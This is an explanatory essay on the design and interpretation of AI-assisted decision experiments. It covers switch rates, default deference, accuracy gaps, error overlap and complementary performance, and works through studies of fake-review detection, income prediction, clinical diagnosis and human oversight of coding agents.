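# Designing AI-assisted decision experiments: comparable accuracy, human knowledge advantages and default deference

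## What an AI-assisted decision experiment measures

In an AI-assisted decision experiment, people make judgements with advice from a computer model, and researchers record what people decide and how often they are right. The judgement is usually small and has a known answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a hotel review is fake. The person makes the final decision. Researchers in human-computer interaction and psychology run these studies to find out whether people can accept a model's good advice and reject its bad advice. Concern about how people use automation is older than modern AI. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) starts from the observation that automation often causes trouble because people fail to rely on it appropriately.

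### One trial, step by step

Suppose a participant has to judge whether past borrowers repaid their loans. The screen shows one borrower's age, income and debts, and she answers yes or no. Then an AI model's answer appears, perhaps with an explanation or a confidence score (the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right). She gives a final answer, either keeping her own or adopting the model's. In some studies, she then sees the correct answer before moving on to the next borrower.

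Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge. It is still the standard layout. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, which tested advice from several AIs at once, participants made a yes/no prediction, read the advice and predicted again, rating their confidence on a seven-point scale both times.

Without a participant's first answer, researchers could not tell whether the model changed her mind or she already agreed with it when her final answer matches the model's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice. Four showed the advice from the start (the counts overlap because some papers did both). *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the usual names for the two orders, "human-first"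 and "AI-first".

Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's output affects their behaviour as well as what researchers can measure. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output together with the image, and the others had to commit to a provisional diagnosis first. Those who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised a diagnosis after seeing that the AI differed. So asking for a first diagnosis, which lets researchers observe switching, probably also makes people switch less. The size of this effect is uncertain because the study had only 19 experts, split into two groups. The earlier experiments with lay participants that the paper cites had mixed results. In one there was no detectable difference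 between the orders, while in another answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice.

In a further variant, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had some participants decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. This is, as they say, "a stricter test of trust", because participants cannot judge whether the model's answer seems sensible. It also resembles real situations in which someone must delegate in advance.

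### Ten invented trials

Researchers' terms for the results are easiest to define with a small example, in which the participant has worked through ten borrowers. The table groups the borrowers for ease of reading, but a real experiment would shuffle them.

| Borrower | Repaid? | Her first answer | Model's answer | Her final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
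| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | no | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Her first answers are right for borrowers 1 to 4, 8 and 9, so the *human baseline*, people's accuracy on the study's items without advice, is 60%. (A real study averages this over many participants. Some studies use a separate group who never see the model, because participants who have seen its answers over many trials may have learned from them.) The model is right for borrowers 1 to 7, so the *model baseline*, its accuracy alone on the same items, is 70%. The *accuracy gap* is the model baseline minus the human baseline, here 10 percentage points.

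*Assisted accuracy* is the accuracy of the final answers. She got eight right, so it is 80%, higher than she or the model managed alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call this *complementary performance*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors:

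L(team) < min{ L(human), L(model) }

With L as the error rate, the example gives 0.2 < min{0.4, 0.3}, so the condition holds. Ferrario and colleagues point out that this test is purely relative. A bad team passes if the person and the model are each worse alone, by however small a margin. The margin in the table is one borrower, which would be noise in a real study.

A yes/no task has only two possible answers, so whenever the participant and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on borrowers 5 to 9. If she had chosen correctly all five times, she would have scored 90%. She would still have missed borrower 10, because both of them were wrong and nothing on the screen prompted her to reconsider.

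She adopted the model's answer for borrowers 5 and 6, two of the five cases in which they initially disagreed, so her *switch rate* is 40%. Her *agreement rate*, the share of all trials in which the final answer equals the model's, is 70% (borrowers 1 to 6 and 10). The agreement rate is higher because it includes five cases in which she and the model had the same answer before she saw any advice. Those cases carry no information about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat switching as the stricter measure. Comparing switch rates across designs can mislead, however, because when participants cannot see the model's answer, there are no visible disagreements to count, and Zhang and colleagues instead report the share of *all* trials that participants handed over.

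### More trust, or trust in the right cases

*Default deference* is the policy of following the model every time, without judging the case at hand. If she had used this policy, her switch rate and agreement rate would both have been 100%, and her assisted accuracy would have been 70%, because her final answers would have been the model's.

In the table, however, she switched on two of the three disagreements in which the model was right and on neither of the two in which it was wrong. *Trust calibration* means following the model more often when it is more likely to be right, and she was calibrated, as far as five disagreements can show. Researchers can test for calibration by checking whether people switch more often when the model is correct, as here, or when its confidence score is high.

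Her switch rate would not have shown any of this. A second participant with the same first answers could switch for borrowers 8 and 9 and keep her answers for 5, 6 and 7. She would have the same 40% switch rate and 70% agreement rate, and she would be right four times in ten. Raees and Papangelis make the general criticism that neither rate measures whether reliance was appropriate. Researchers have developed formal measures that distinguish the two participants.

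Zhang and colleagues distinguish *enhancing* trust from *calibrating* it. Telling people that a model scores 90% on a benchmark may well enhance their trust, so that they accept more of its advice, but it doesn't help them decide which advice to accept. The effect on accuracy then depends on where people start. Someone who never switches scores 60% on the ten borrowers and would rise to 70% if the message made her always switch, regardless of the case. The same change in behavior would lower the score of the participant in the table from 80% to 70%.

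Papers in this literature use "trust" in different senses, which can mislead readers. Raees and Papangelis use "trust" for an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, and "reliance" for observable behaviour. A person may rely on a system she does not much trust because she has nothing better. Zhang and colleagues measure trust by switching and agreement, so their "trust calibration" concerns behaviour. The definition above follows their usage.

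### When compliance passes for success

With a better model that is wrong only about borrower 10, the model baseline is 90% and the accuracy gap is 30 points. She and the model now disagree only on borrowers 5, 6 and 7, and the model is right about all three, so every switch to its answer is an improvement. Anything that makes her switch more often, whether an informative explanation or a reassuring logo, will raise her assisted accuracy. The researchers can then report that their explanation helped people make better decisions when it only made them more compliant. A large accuracy gap is therefore a design problem, because default deference raises accuracy so much that the headline result cannot show whether anyone learned to tell good advice from bad.

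Real models make a few errors that an attentive person could catch, but if the model is much more accurate than people, catching those errors hardly changes average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues interpret an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan this way. Participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People alone scored 51%, close to guessing, and the model scored 87%. Every display Lai and Tan tried raised both accuracy and acceptance of the model's predictions, but acceptance rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

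That experiment was typical of its time. Bansal and colleagues tabulated eight results from studies of AI explanations and found complementary performance in none of them. In the deceptive-review task, the assisted participants reached 74.6% accuracy, well above people alone but more than 12 points below the model. The first comparison alone would make the explanations look successful, but the second shows that the model did better without the people. To address this, Bansal and colleagues selected items on which the model was about as accurate as the participants, so that following it blindly would no longer be the best strategy.

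Many researchers still do not report how assisted people compare with the AI alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) separated "human augmentation", in which assisted people beat unassisted people, from "human-AI synergy", in which they beat both unassisted people and the AI. It found augmentation on average but no synergy. Its automated successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 effect sizes, assisted people outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone. In that subset, assisted people did worse than whichever was better, unassisted people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

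Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of how much AI helped was whether the person or the AI was better alone. People gained much more when the AI was better. Default deference and careful use of good advice would both produce this pattern, and the averages cannot separate the two. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and their pool mixes decisions with creative work and accuracy with speed, so it is weak evidence about any particular yes/no task. The missing model baselines are harder to excuse, because running the model alone on the study's items takes very little effort.

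### Why this matters for oversight

Compliance with a better model may be fine for a firm that only wants more correct loan decisions, but it is useless where the person is there to catch the model's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, and lists error detection as one of the main ways oversight works. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). The same article includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

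In the earlier example of ten borrowers, a participant who oversees the original model and defers to it by default corrects none of its three errors, yet her accuracy is 10 points higher than it would be without the model. With the better model, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she still contributes nothing as an overseer. An experimenter who reports only the improvement over unassisted people would rate her a success in both cases.

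Experimenters can measure error-catching more directly by planting errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Accepting the agent's work on these two tasks earned no credit, however well the agent did on the others. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses for which they gave a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

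Time on task separated the outcomes much better than confidence did. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on defects they resolved and under 6 on those they missed. Subject knowledge also seems to have helped. Self-described beginners resolved about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such association with experience using AI agents.

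## What following the model pays at different levels of accuracy

When a model is more accurate than a person, the person can improve their accuracy by following it blindly, and the gain equals the difference between their accuracy and the model's. Experimenters can calculate this gain from the two baseline accuracies before recruiting anyone for the main study.

### The switching identity

Call the human baseline H and the model baseline M. *Opportunity* is the share of all items on which the person is right and the model wrong. *Risk* is the share on which the person is wrong and the model right. The names fit someone supervising the model: opportunity is her chance to correct it, and risk is her chance to overrule a right answer. Items that both get right count towards both baselines and cancel out of the difference, so

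M − H = risk − opportunity

For the ten borrowers in the earlier example, only the model was right about borrowers 5, 6 and 7, and only the participant was right about 8 and 9. Risk is 30%, opportunity is 20%, and the accuracy gap is 10 points.

Now suppose she adopts the model's answer in a fraction s of disagreements, and s is the same whether the model is right or wrong. She keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. Switching gains her s × risk and costs her s × opportunity, so on average

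assisted accuracy = H + s × (risk − opportunity) = H + s(M − H)

Her accuracy is H if she never switches to the model's answer and M if she always does, and it rises in a straight line between the two as she switches more often. Once H and M are fixed, how often she and the model disagree makes no difference. The formula also holds for multiple-choice questions, where she and the model can give different wrong answers, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change her score.

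The slope of that line is the accuracy gap. A new display might make people switch to the model's answer in 50% of their disagreements instead of 40%, without helping them choose when to switch. If people score 51.1% alone and the model scores 87.0%, that 10-percentage-point increase in switching adds 3.6 points of accuracy. At 65% and 75%, the baselines in the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it adds 1 point. If people and the model are equally accurate, it adds nothing, and if the model is less accurate, it lowers people's accuracy.

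The identity also gives a benchmark for people who choose which disagreements to switch in. The participant in the ten-borrower example switched in 40% of disagreements, and switching at random at that rate would have given her 64% on average. She scored 80%, so switching in the right cases added 16 points. The second participant also switched in 40% of disagreements, but in the wrong ones, and scored 40%, 24 points below the benchmark.

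### Fake hotel reviews and a 36-point gap

The 51.1% and 87.0% figures come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). The study used reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and half fakes that crowdworkers were paid to write. The model was a linear classifier whose only input was which words a review contained. Lai and Tan recruited 80 crowdworkers for each condition, and each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

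The nine conditions ranged from no help to a prediction with a statement of the model's accuracy. In three of them, participants saw an explanation without the prediction: highlighted words, a heatmap that shaded the most heavily weighted words darkest, or two similar reviews with their true labels. These explanations helped only slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant only for the two kinds of word highlighting. Showing the prediction helped much more. The last column below gives the rate of blind switching that would produce each score, calculated with the switching identity.

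| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy | Blind switch rate that gives the same score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1% | 0% |
| Prediction | 61.9% | 30% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 52% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% | 60% |
| Prediction and "accuracy of approximately 87%" | 74.6% | 65% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% | 100% |

The blind switch rates are hypothetical, because participants saw the prediction from the start and never gave a first answer. But people with no idea which predictions to trust could have produced all of these scores, so the accuracy figures are not evidence that the heatmap helped anyone judge a prediction.

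Lai and Tan also measured how often people's final answers matched the model's prediction, and they call this agreement rate trust. Agreement was 78.7% with the heatmap and 73.4% with a heatmap that highlighted words at random, which was still significantly higher than with the prediction alone. They take the 5-point difference between the two heatmaps as a sign that people got real information from the genuine one, but people could equally have found sensible-looking highlights more persuasive than random ones.

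If people had learned something from the highlights, they should have become better at rejecting wrong predictions. In all five conditions with a prediction, participants accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was significant in only two, the one with the accuracy statement and the one with random highlights. It was not significant with the genuine heatmap. The published totals imply that participants who saw this heatmap accepted more of both the right predictions (about 79%) and the wrong ones (about 74%) than people who saw only the prediction, who accepted at most about 66% of either.

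In a follow-up, Lai and Tan changed only the accuracy they claimed for the model, to 70%, 60% or 50%. A yes/no model with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so participants who believed that claim should have ignored the model. Yet those who read "50%" agreed with the model more than participants who read no claim, and they scored significantly higher. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant being right "5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10 points, to roughly the level without any claim. The model was in fact much more accurate than the participants, so following it more often raised their scores even when they did so because they misunderstood the claim.

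Lai and Tan acknowledge that accuracy and trust rise together in their data because the model is so much better than the people. Their main concern was how much control people keep over the decision.

### Why equal averages are not enough

Matching the two baselines removes the reward for blind following, but it doesn't guarantee that a careful participant has anything to do. Consider a perfect selector, who picks the right answer in every disagreement. She misses only the items that both she and the model get wrong, so her accuracy is

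ceiling = 1 − (share both get wrong) = H + risk = M + opportunity

Her gain over the better of the two sources is therefore the smaller of risk and opportunity, which is the opportunity if the model is better.

The baselines alone do not fix this ceiling. It depends on *error overlap*, the extent to which people and the model are wrong on the same items. With people at 65% and the model at 75%, overlap can range from complete to none:

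| Error overlap | Both wrong | Opportunity | Risk | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full: people miss everything the model misses | 25% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Independent errors | 8.75% | 16.25% | 26.25% | 91.25% |
| No shared errors | 0% | 25% | 35% | 100% |

Risk minus opportunity is 10 points in every row, so blindly following the model produces the same gain in each, while the gain from judging its advice ranges from 0 to 25 points above the model. With full overlap, default deference is the best possible strategy, so a finding that people deferred would not show that they had made a mistake.

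Even when people and the model are equally accurate on average, how much the advice can help or hurt depends on how much their errors overlap. If both score 70% on a yes/no task and miss exactly the same items, they never disagree, so the advice never changes an answer. If their errors are independent, the model alone is right on 21% of items (the opportunity) and people alone are right on another 21% (the risk). Someone who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed would score 91%, which is the ceiling. An experimenter who wants comparable performance therefore needs pilot answers for each item, as well as the two averages, to count how often each is right when the other is wrong.

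Even then, the ceiling is optimistic, because opportunity includes cases where people are right by luck. A participant can use an opportunity only if she has some sign that her answer is better than the model's. In the hotel-review task, opportunity would be about 6.6% and the ceiling nearly 94% if people's errors were independent of the model's. But people who score 51% on a yes/no task are mostly guessing, so they are right on about half of the model's errors by luck and can't tell which half.

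### How good does the choosing have to be?

Participants don't choose perfectly between their own answers and the model's, but a team can still beat its better member if the participant chooses well enough. Suppose the model is the better member. The participant's results differ from the model's only where the two disagree and she keeps her own answer. On a yes/no task, she beats the model if and only if more than half of the answers she keeps in those disagreements are right.

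Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this formally in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and call the condition Human Correction. If the person is the better source, the corresponding condition is that more than half of her switches are to a right answer. Both results assume, as the switching identity does, that she never abandons an answer she shares with the model. Campagner and colleagues make no assumption about how people reach their decisions, so the theorem covers any way of using the advice.

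To beat the model, a participant must be right in more than half of the disagreements where she keeps her own answer. A larger accuracy gap makes this harder. If errors are independent, a participant with 65% accuracy is right in 38% of her disagreements with a model that has 75% accuracy. At 51.1% and 87.0%, she is right in under 14%. When the two are equally accurate, she is right in exactly half, so any ability to choose which answers to keep puts her ahead of the model. The best argument for comparable performance is that even a small amount of real judgement then shows up in the accuracy figures.

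Campagner and colleagues apply their framework to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. Some of the AIs were simulated. The published counts are detailed enough to work out opportunity, risk and the ceiling:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Opportunity | Risk | Ceiling | Clinicians with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
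| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 14% | 18% | 95% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 10% | 21% | 80% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 9% | 20% | 93% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 9% | 12% | 90% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 17% | 16% | 95% | 88% |
| Colitis activity, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 15% | 12% | 95% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 14% | 10% | 87% | 80% |

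In the last three tasks, clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI, and clinicians with AI beat both baselines. In the first four, the AI alone was better than clinicians alone, and assisted clinicians finished below the AI even though there was room to improve on it. On knee MRIs, the AI was right on 80.2% of cases and clinicians were right on 14.4% that the AI got wrong (the opportunity), so the ceiling was 94.6%. The ECG task had a lower ceiling because clinicians and the AI were both wrong on 20% of cases, compared with the 12% expected if their errors were independent.

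Clinicians relied on the AI too little in the four failures, although Campagner and colleagues describe these as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. By their own counts, clinicians in those four tasks kept their first diagnosis in 68% to 87% of disagreements. The knee radiologists switched in only 46 of the 284 disagreements in which the AI was right. They scored 77% and would have scored 80% with default deference.

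The ECG readers switched to the AI's answer in 41% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 14% of those where it was wrong, which is trust calibration by the usual definition. This selectivity raised the share of right answers among those they kept from 32% to 41%, which is still less than half. People can be well calibrated in this sense and still score worse than someone who always follows the model.

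The 9-point gain in the spinal X-ray study calls for some caution because it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The orthopaedists also changed their answer in 26 of the 191 cases in which the AI had agreed with them. The simple formulas rule this out, but Campagner and colleagues give a more general theorem that allows for it.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that when the correlation between a person's errors and a model's is above some threshold, no rule for combining their two answers and confidence ratings can beat the better of the two. When errors overlap heavily, they reason, the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both sides are unsure, so confidence no longer helps to choose between the two answers. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average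 over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The general idea is sound, but I would not — and experimenters should not — use the printed formula to plan a study.

The formula is an approximation for two sources of similar accuracy near chance level. At accuracies of 65% and 75%, it gives a threshold of about 1.1, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Even full error overlap at those accuracies produces a correlation of only 0.79, so the formula rules nothing out. The verbal summary is also confusing because it gives an example in which the threshold rises with accuracy, then a claim that near-perfect agents need almost uncorrelated errors. Counting opportunity and risk in pilot data is simpler and needs no model of confidence. The result also doesn't cover people who reconsider a case and find a new answer, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

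### Earlier experiments in the same terms

The switching identity gives another way to read the table of earlier explanation studies that Bansal and colleagues compiled. Seven of its eight entries include numbers. The last column below shows the share of the gap between the human and model baselines that assisted participants closed. For the accuracy results, this share is also the blind switch rate that would give the same score.

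| Task and measure | People alone | Model alone | Assisted people | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake reviews, 2018 (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake reviews, 2020 (accuracy) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Loan defaults (normalised forecast score) | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 68% |
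| Low blood oxygen (AUC, a ranking score) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
| House prices (average error) | $331k | $200k | $232k | 76% |

In the 2020 review study, Lai, Liu and Tan tried teaching people the model's patterns in tutorials before the task. The study's figures are close to those of the original.

In every row, assisted people scored between the two baselines. Partial blind following would produce this result, but a mixture of good choices and stubborn mistakes could too. For papers with several results, Bansal and colleagues picked the one in which people and the model were closest, so the gaps in the table are, if anything, smaller than typical.

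Bansal and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the lack of complementary performance. One is that a large accuracy gap between people and the model leaves little room for it and makes people more likely to miss everything the model misses, which is the full-overlap case. The other is that pay, the format of explanations or missing confidence scores pushed people towards simple rules such as always trusting the AI. They concede that a much less accurate partner can be valuable if its errors are independent. They start with comparable accuracy because, if explanations can't produce complementary performance there, they are even less likely to do so when one side is far more accurate.

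### What 106 experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide a much larger test in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the meta-analysis mentioned earlier that found augmentation but no synergy. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They included only experiments that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effects are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

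| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisted people against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Assisted people against the better source | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Where the AI was better, assisted people still beat unassisted people by 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85), so they finished between unassisted people and the AI alone, as in the table of earlier studies. The switching identity predicts this for anyone who follows the model some of the time. Someone who switches blindly at rate s falls short of the model by (1 − s) times the gap between the model's accuracy and their own, which is enough to explain the −0.54.

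The studies in which people outperformed the AI are more informative. Switching to the AI's answers indiscriminately would have lowered people's performance below their own baseline, but they rose above it by 0.46. At least some of these participants must therefore have taken the AI's advice selectively, or used it to find answers they would otherwise have missed.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, and Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Their main example is one study in which two tasks had the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was 73% accurate on both. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on bird images.

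Although the example holds a lot constant, it cannot separate the effect of the accuracy gap from that of the task. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 73%, so the gap changed only because people are good at identifying birds and bad at spotting fake reviews. People can check the AI's answer against a picture of a bird, but most readers of a fake review have nothing to check the answer against. If being able to check the answer is what matters, making the AI worse at spotting fake reviews would close the gap without making people any better at judging its advice.

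The meta-analysis has this problem throughout, since nobody assigned gaps to tasks at random. Its experiments range from doctors reading scans to crowdworkers judging text, and their effects vary widely. Differences between studies, rather than sampling error, account for nearly 98% of the variation in the synergy results. Results also differed by type of task. Decision tasks showed a loss against the better source (−0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10), while tasks in which people created something showed a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero (0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). To isolate the effect of the gap, an experimenter has to vary it within one task while keeping the participants and the kind of advice the same.

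### The better of two noisy baselines

Comparing a team with "the better source" also biases the result against the team. Each baseline is an estimate, and the higher of two estimates tends to be high partly by luck. Suppose people and the model are both truly 70% accurate, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The higher estimate will average about 71.7%, so a team that is also 70% accurate will appear to lose by 1.7 points. With a true gap of 10 points, the bias nearly disappears, because chance almost never changes which source comes out ahead.

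So the bias is worst in studies that aim for comparable performance. It makes complementary performance harder to find, so the pooled −0.23 is probably a little too low, and this bias, at least, cannot explain the 0.46. A researcher can avoid it by comparing the team with each baseline separately and claiming complementary performance only if the team clearly beats both.

Noise in the human baseline could also account for some of the link between large accuracy gaps and large gains from assistance, even if the gap had no influence on behaviour. If the unassisted group does badly by chance, both the gap and the gain look larger, because both are calculated by subtracting that group's accuracy. Larger unassisted groups reduce the problem, and estimating the gap from a separate sample removes it.

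### Rare errors

One referee raised a more basic objection, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that either people or the AI usually perform better on average at a given task, so combining them will seldom improve the average. The referee added that organisations keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors, which barely affect average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues replied that in many experiments, including Bansal and colleagues', the combination did better than either people or the AI alone. They accepted the point about rare errors and suggested measures that weight each error by its severity.

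Another referee doubted that it should be called "weak synergy" when a strong AI improves weak performers' results, since Google and Word also help people in that sense. Vaccaro and colleagues changed the term to "augmentation".

Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 cases right, and an overseer catches five of its ten errors but wrongly overrules it ten times. Accuracy falls from 99% to 98.5%, so by the usual test she makes the system worse. But if an uncorrected error does 100 units of harm and a needless override does one, she reduces the total harm from 1,000 units to 510.

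## The income-prediction experiment

In Lai and Tan's fake-review study, the model was so much more accurate than people that they could add little to it. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment around the situation that usually justifies leaving a human expert in charge, where the expert is about as accurate as the model and has relevant information the model lacks (a *knowledge advantage*). They tried to reproduce both features with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had no particular expertise. To narrow the accuracy gap, they trained the workers and chose cases on which the model would do worse than usual. To give some workers a knowledge advantage, they removed one attribute from the model and told those workers about it.

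### The task and the eight conditions

Participants read profiles of real people and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from the Adult dataset, a public extract of the 1994 US census covering 48,842 people. Each profile listed eight attributes: age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, race, sex and weekly working hours. Zhang and colleagues kept these eight of the dataset's 14 attributes because they mattered most for the prediction. Their model was a gradient-boosted decision tree, a standard method for tabular data that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

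The task needs no specialist knowledge, but everyday intuition is unreliable here because a $50,000 salary was worth far more in 1994 than in 2020. Anyone who judged by 2020 wages would probably have answered "yes" too often.

Each of the 72 participants did 20 training trials and then 40 task trials, and part of their pay depended on accuracy. In each task trial, participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to keep it or use the model's. The experiment varied whether they saw the model's prediction when deciding, whether they saw its confidence score, and whether the model had access to marital status. These three factors gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, with nine participants in each.

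Nine people per condition is very few, but the analysis tests one factor by pooling over the other two. The test of confidence scores therefore compares the 36 people who saw them with the 36 who did not. The test of the knowledge advantage also compares two groups of 36.

### Raising the people and lowering the model

During training, participants learned the right answer after every case. They also had a reference column beside the profile, which showed the chance of a high income for each attribute value taken alone. If half of all managers in the data earned more than $50,000, for example, the column would show 50% next to "manager". Participants therefore didn't have to guess at 1994 wages, but they still had the hard part of the task, which was to judge how the attributes combine, as with a 23-year-old manager who works part-time.

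Zhang and colleagues lowered the model's accuracy by changing the mix of cases. The model was right on 84% of ordinary cases. Its confidence scores ran from 50% to 100%, and the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence. This table shows the effect on the accuracy of a *calibrated* model, one whose confidence scores match how often it is right. The shares of ordinary cases are invented, but they give the correct average accuracy of 84%.

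| Model's confidence | Accuracy if calibrated | Share of ordinary cases (invented) | Task trials | Expected right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60% | 55% | 10% | 8 | 4.4 |
| 60–70% | 65% | 10% | 8 | 5.2 |
| 70–80% | 75% | 10% | 8 | 6.0 |
| 80–90% | 85% | 20% | 8 | 6.8 |
| 90–100% | 95% | 50% | 8 | 7.6 |
| All cases | | 84% right | 40 | 30.0 (75%) |

Most ordinary cases are easy for the model, and equal sampling excludes many of them. The average falls to the midpoint of the scale, (55 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 75%, whatever the original mix was.

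With this method, researchers don't have to build a deliberately bad model or show participants fake advice, and a confidence score of 90% still means that the model is right about nine times in ten. The method also supplies enough low-confidence cases to test whether people treat them differently, which is the main purpose of a study on trust calibration. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) uses a coarser version on the same dataset, with ten cases at an average model confidence of 0.6 and ten at 0.9, which again averages 75%.

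However, the profiles on which the model has low confidence usually have attributes that suggest different incomes, such as a high level of education and a short working week, and people are likely to find them hard too. Sampling more of them therefore lowers the human baseline as well as the model's accuracy, so the gap closes by less than the nine points that the model loses. The reference column may also make people more prone to the model's mistakes, because it comes from the same kind of data that the model learned from and people learn the same regularities from it.

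Participants' own predictions were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. The human figure looks reliable despite the small sample, because *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a similar one. Its 270 participants saw the same eight attributes after a tutorial on how income varied with each, and averaged 63.85% accuracy over 120 cases without the AI's help.

### Taking marital status away from the model

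For the knowledge-advantage condition, Zhang and colleagues trained another model on the same data without marital status. They told participants in this condition that the model lacked this attribute, and they labelled marital status in the profile as extra information for the participant.

All participants saw marital status, whichever model they worked with. The conditions therefore differed only in the information available to the model and in what participants believed about the model, so any effect had to come from those differences. People who know that a model lacks relevant information have a reason to give less weight to a prediction that differs from their own, at least in cases where the missing information matters.

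Marital status added little accuracy on ordinary cases, where the model without it scored 83% and the full model scored 84%. Marital status may still be related to income, but age, sex and working hours probably carry much of the same information, so a model that has those can largely do without it.

### People used the scores but were no more accurate

Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was high, so the scores improved trust calibration, as Zhang and colleagues had hoped. This is the experiment's most informative positive result, because a display that only made the model look impressive would have increased switching at every confidence level.

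Accuracy did not follow. Participants who saw confidence scores were not significantly more accurate in their final answers than participants who did not.

The knowledge advantage had no detectable main effect on switching, F(1,64) = 0.07, p = .792. The F statistic compares the difference between groups with the spread within them and averages about 1 by chance alone, so 0.07 means that the two groups switched at almost the same rate. The difference in accuracy between the groups, however, varied with the model's confidence level (an interaction effect).

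That interaction deserves little weight because an analysis with four factors (the three that varied between participants, plus confidence level) tests 15 main effects and interactions for each outcome. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The two models also assigned different confidence scores to the same people, so a given confidence band did not contain the same cases for both groups.

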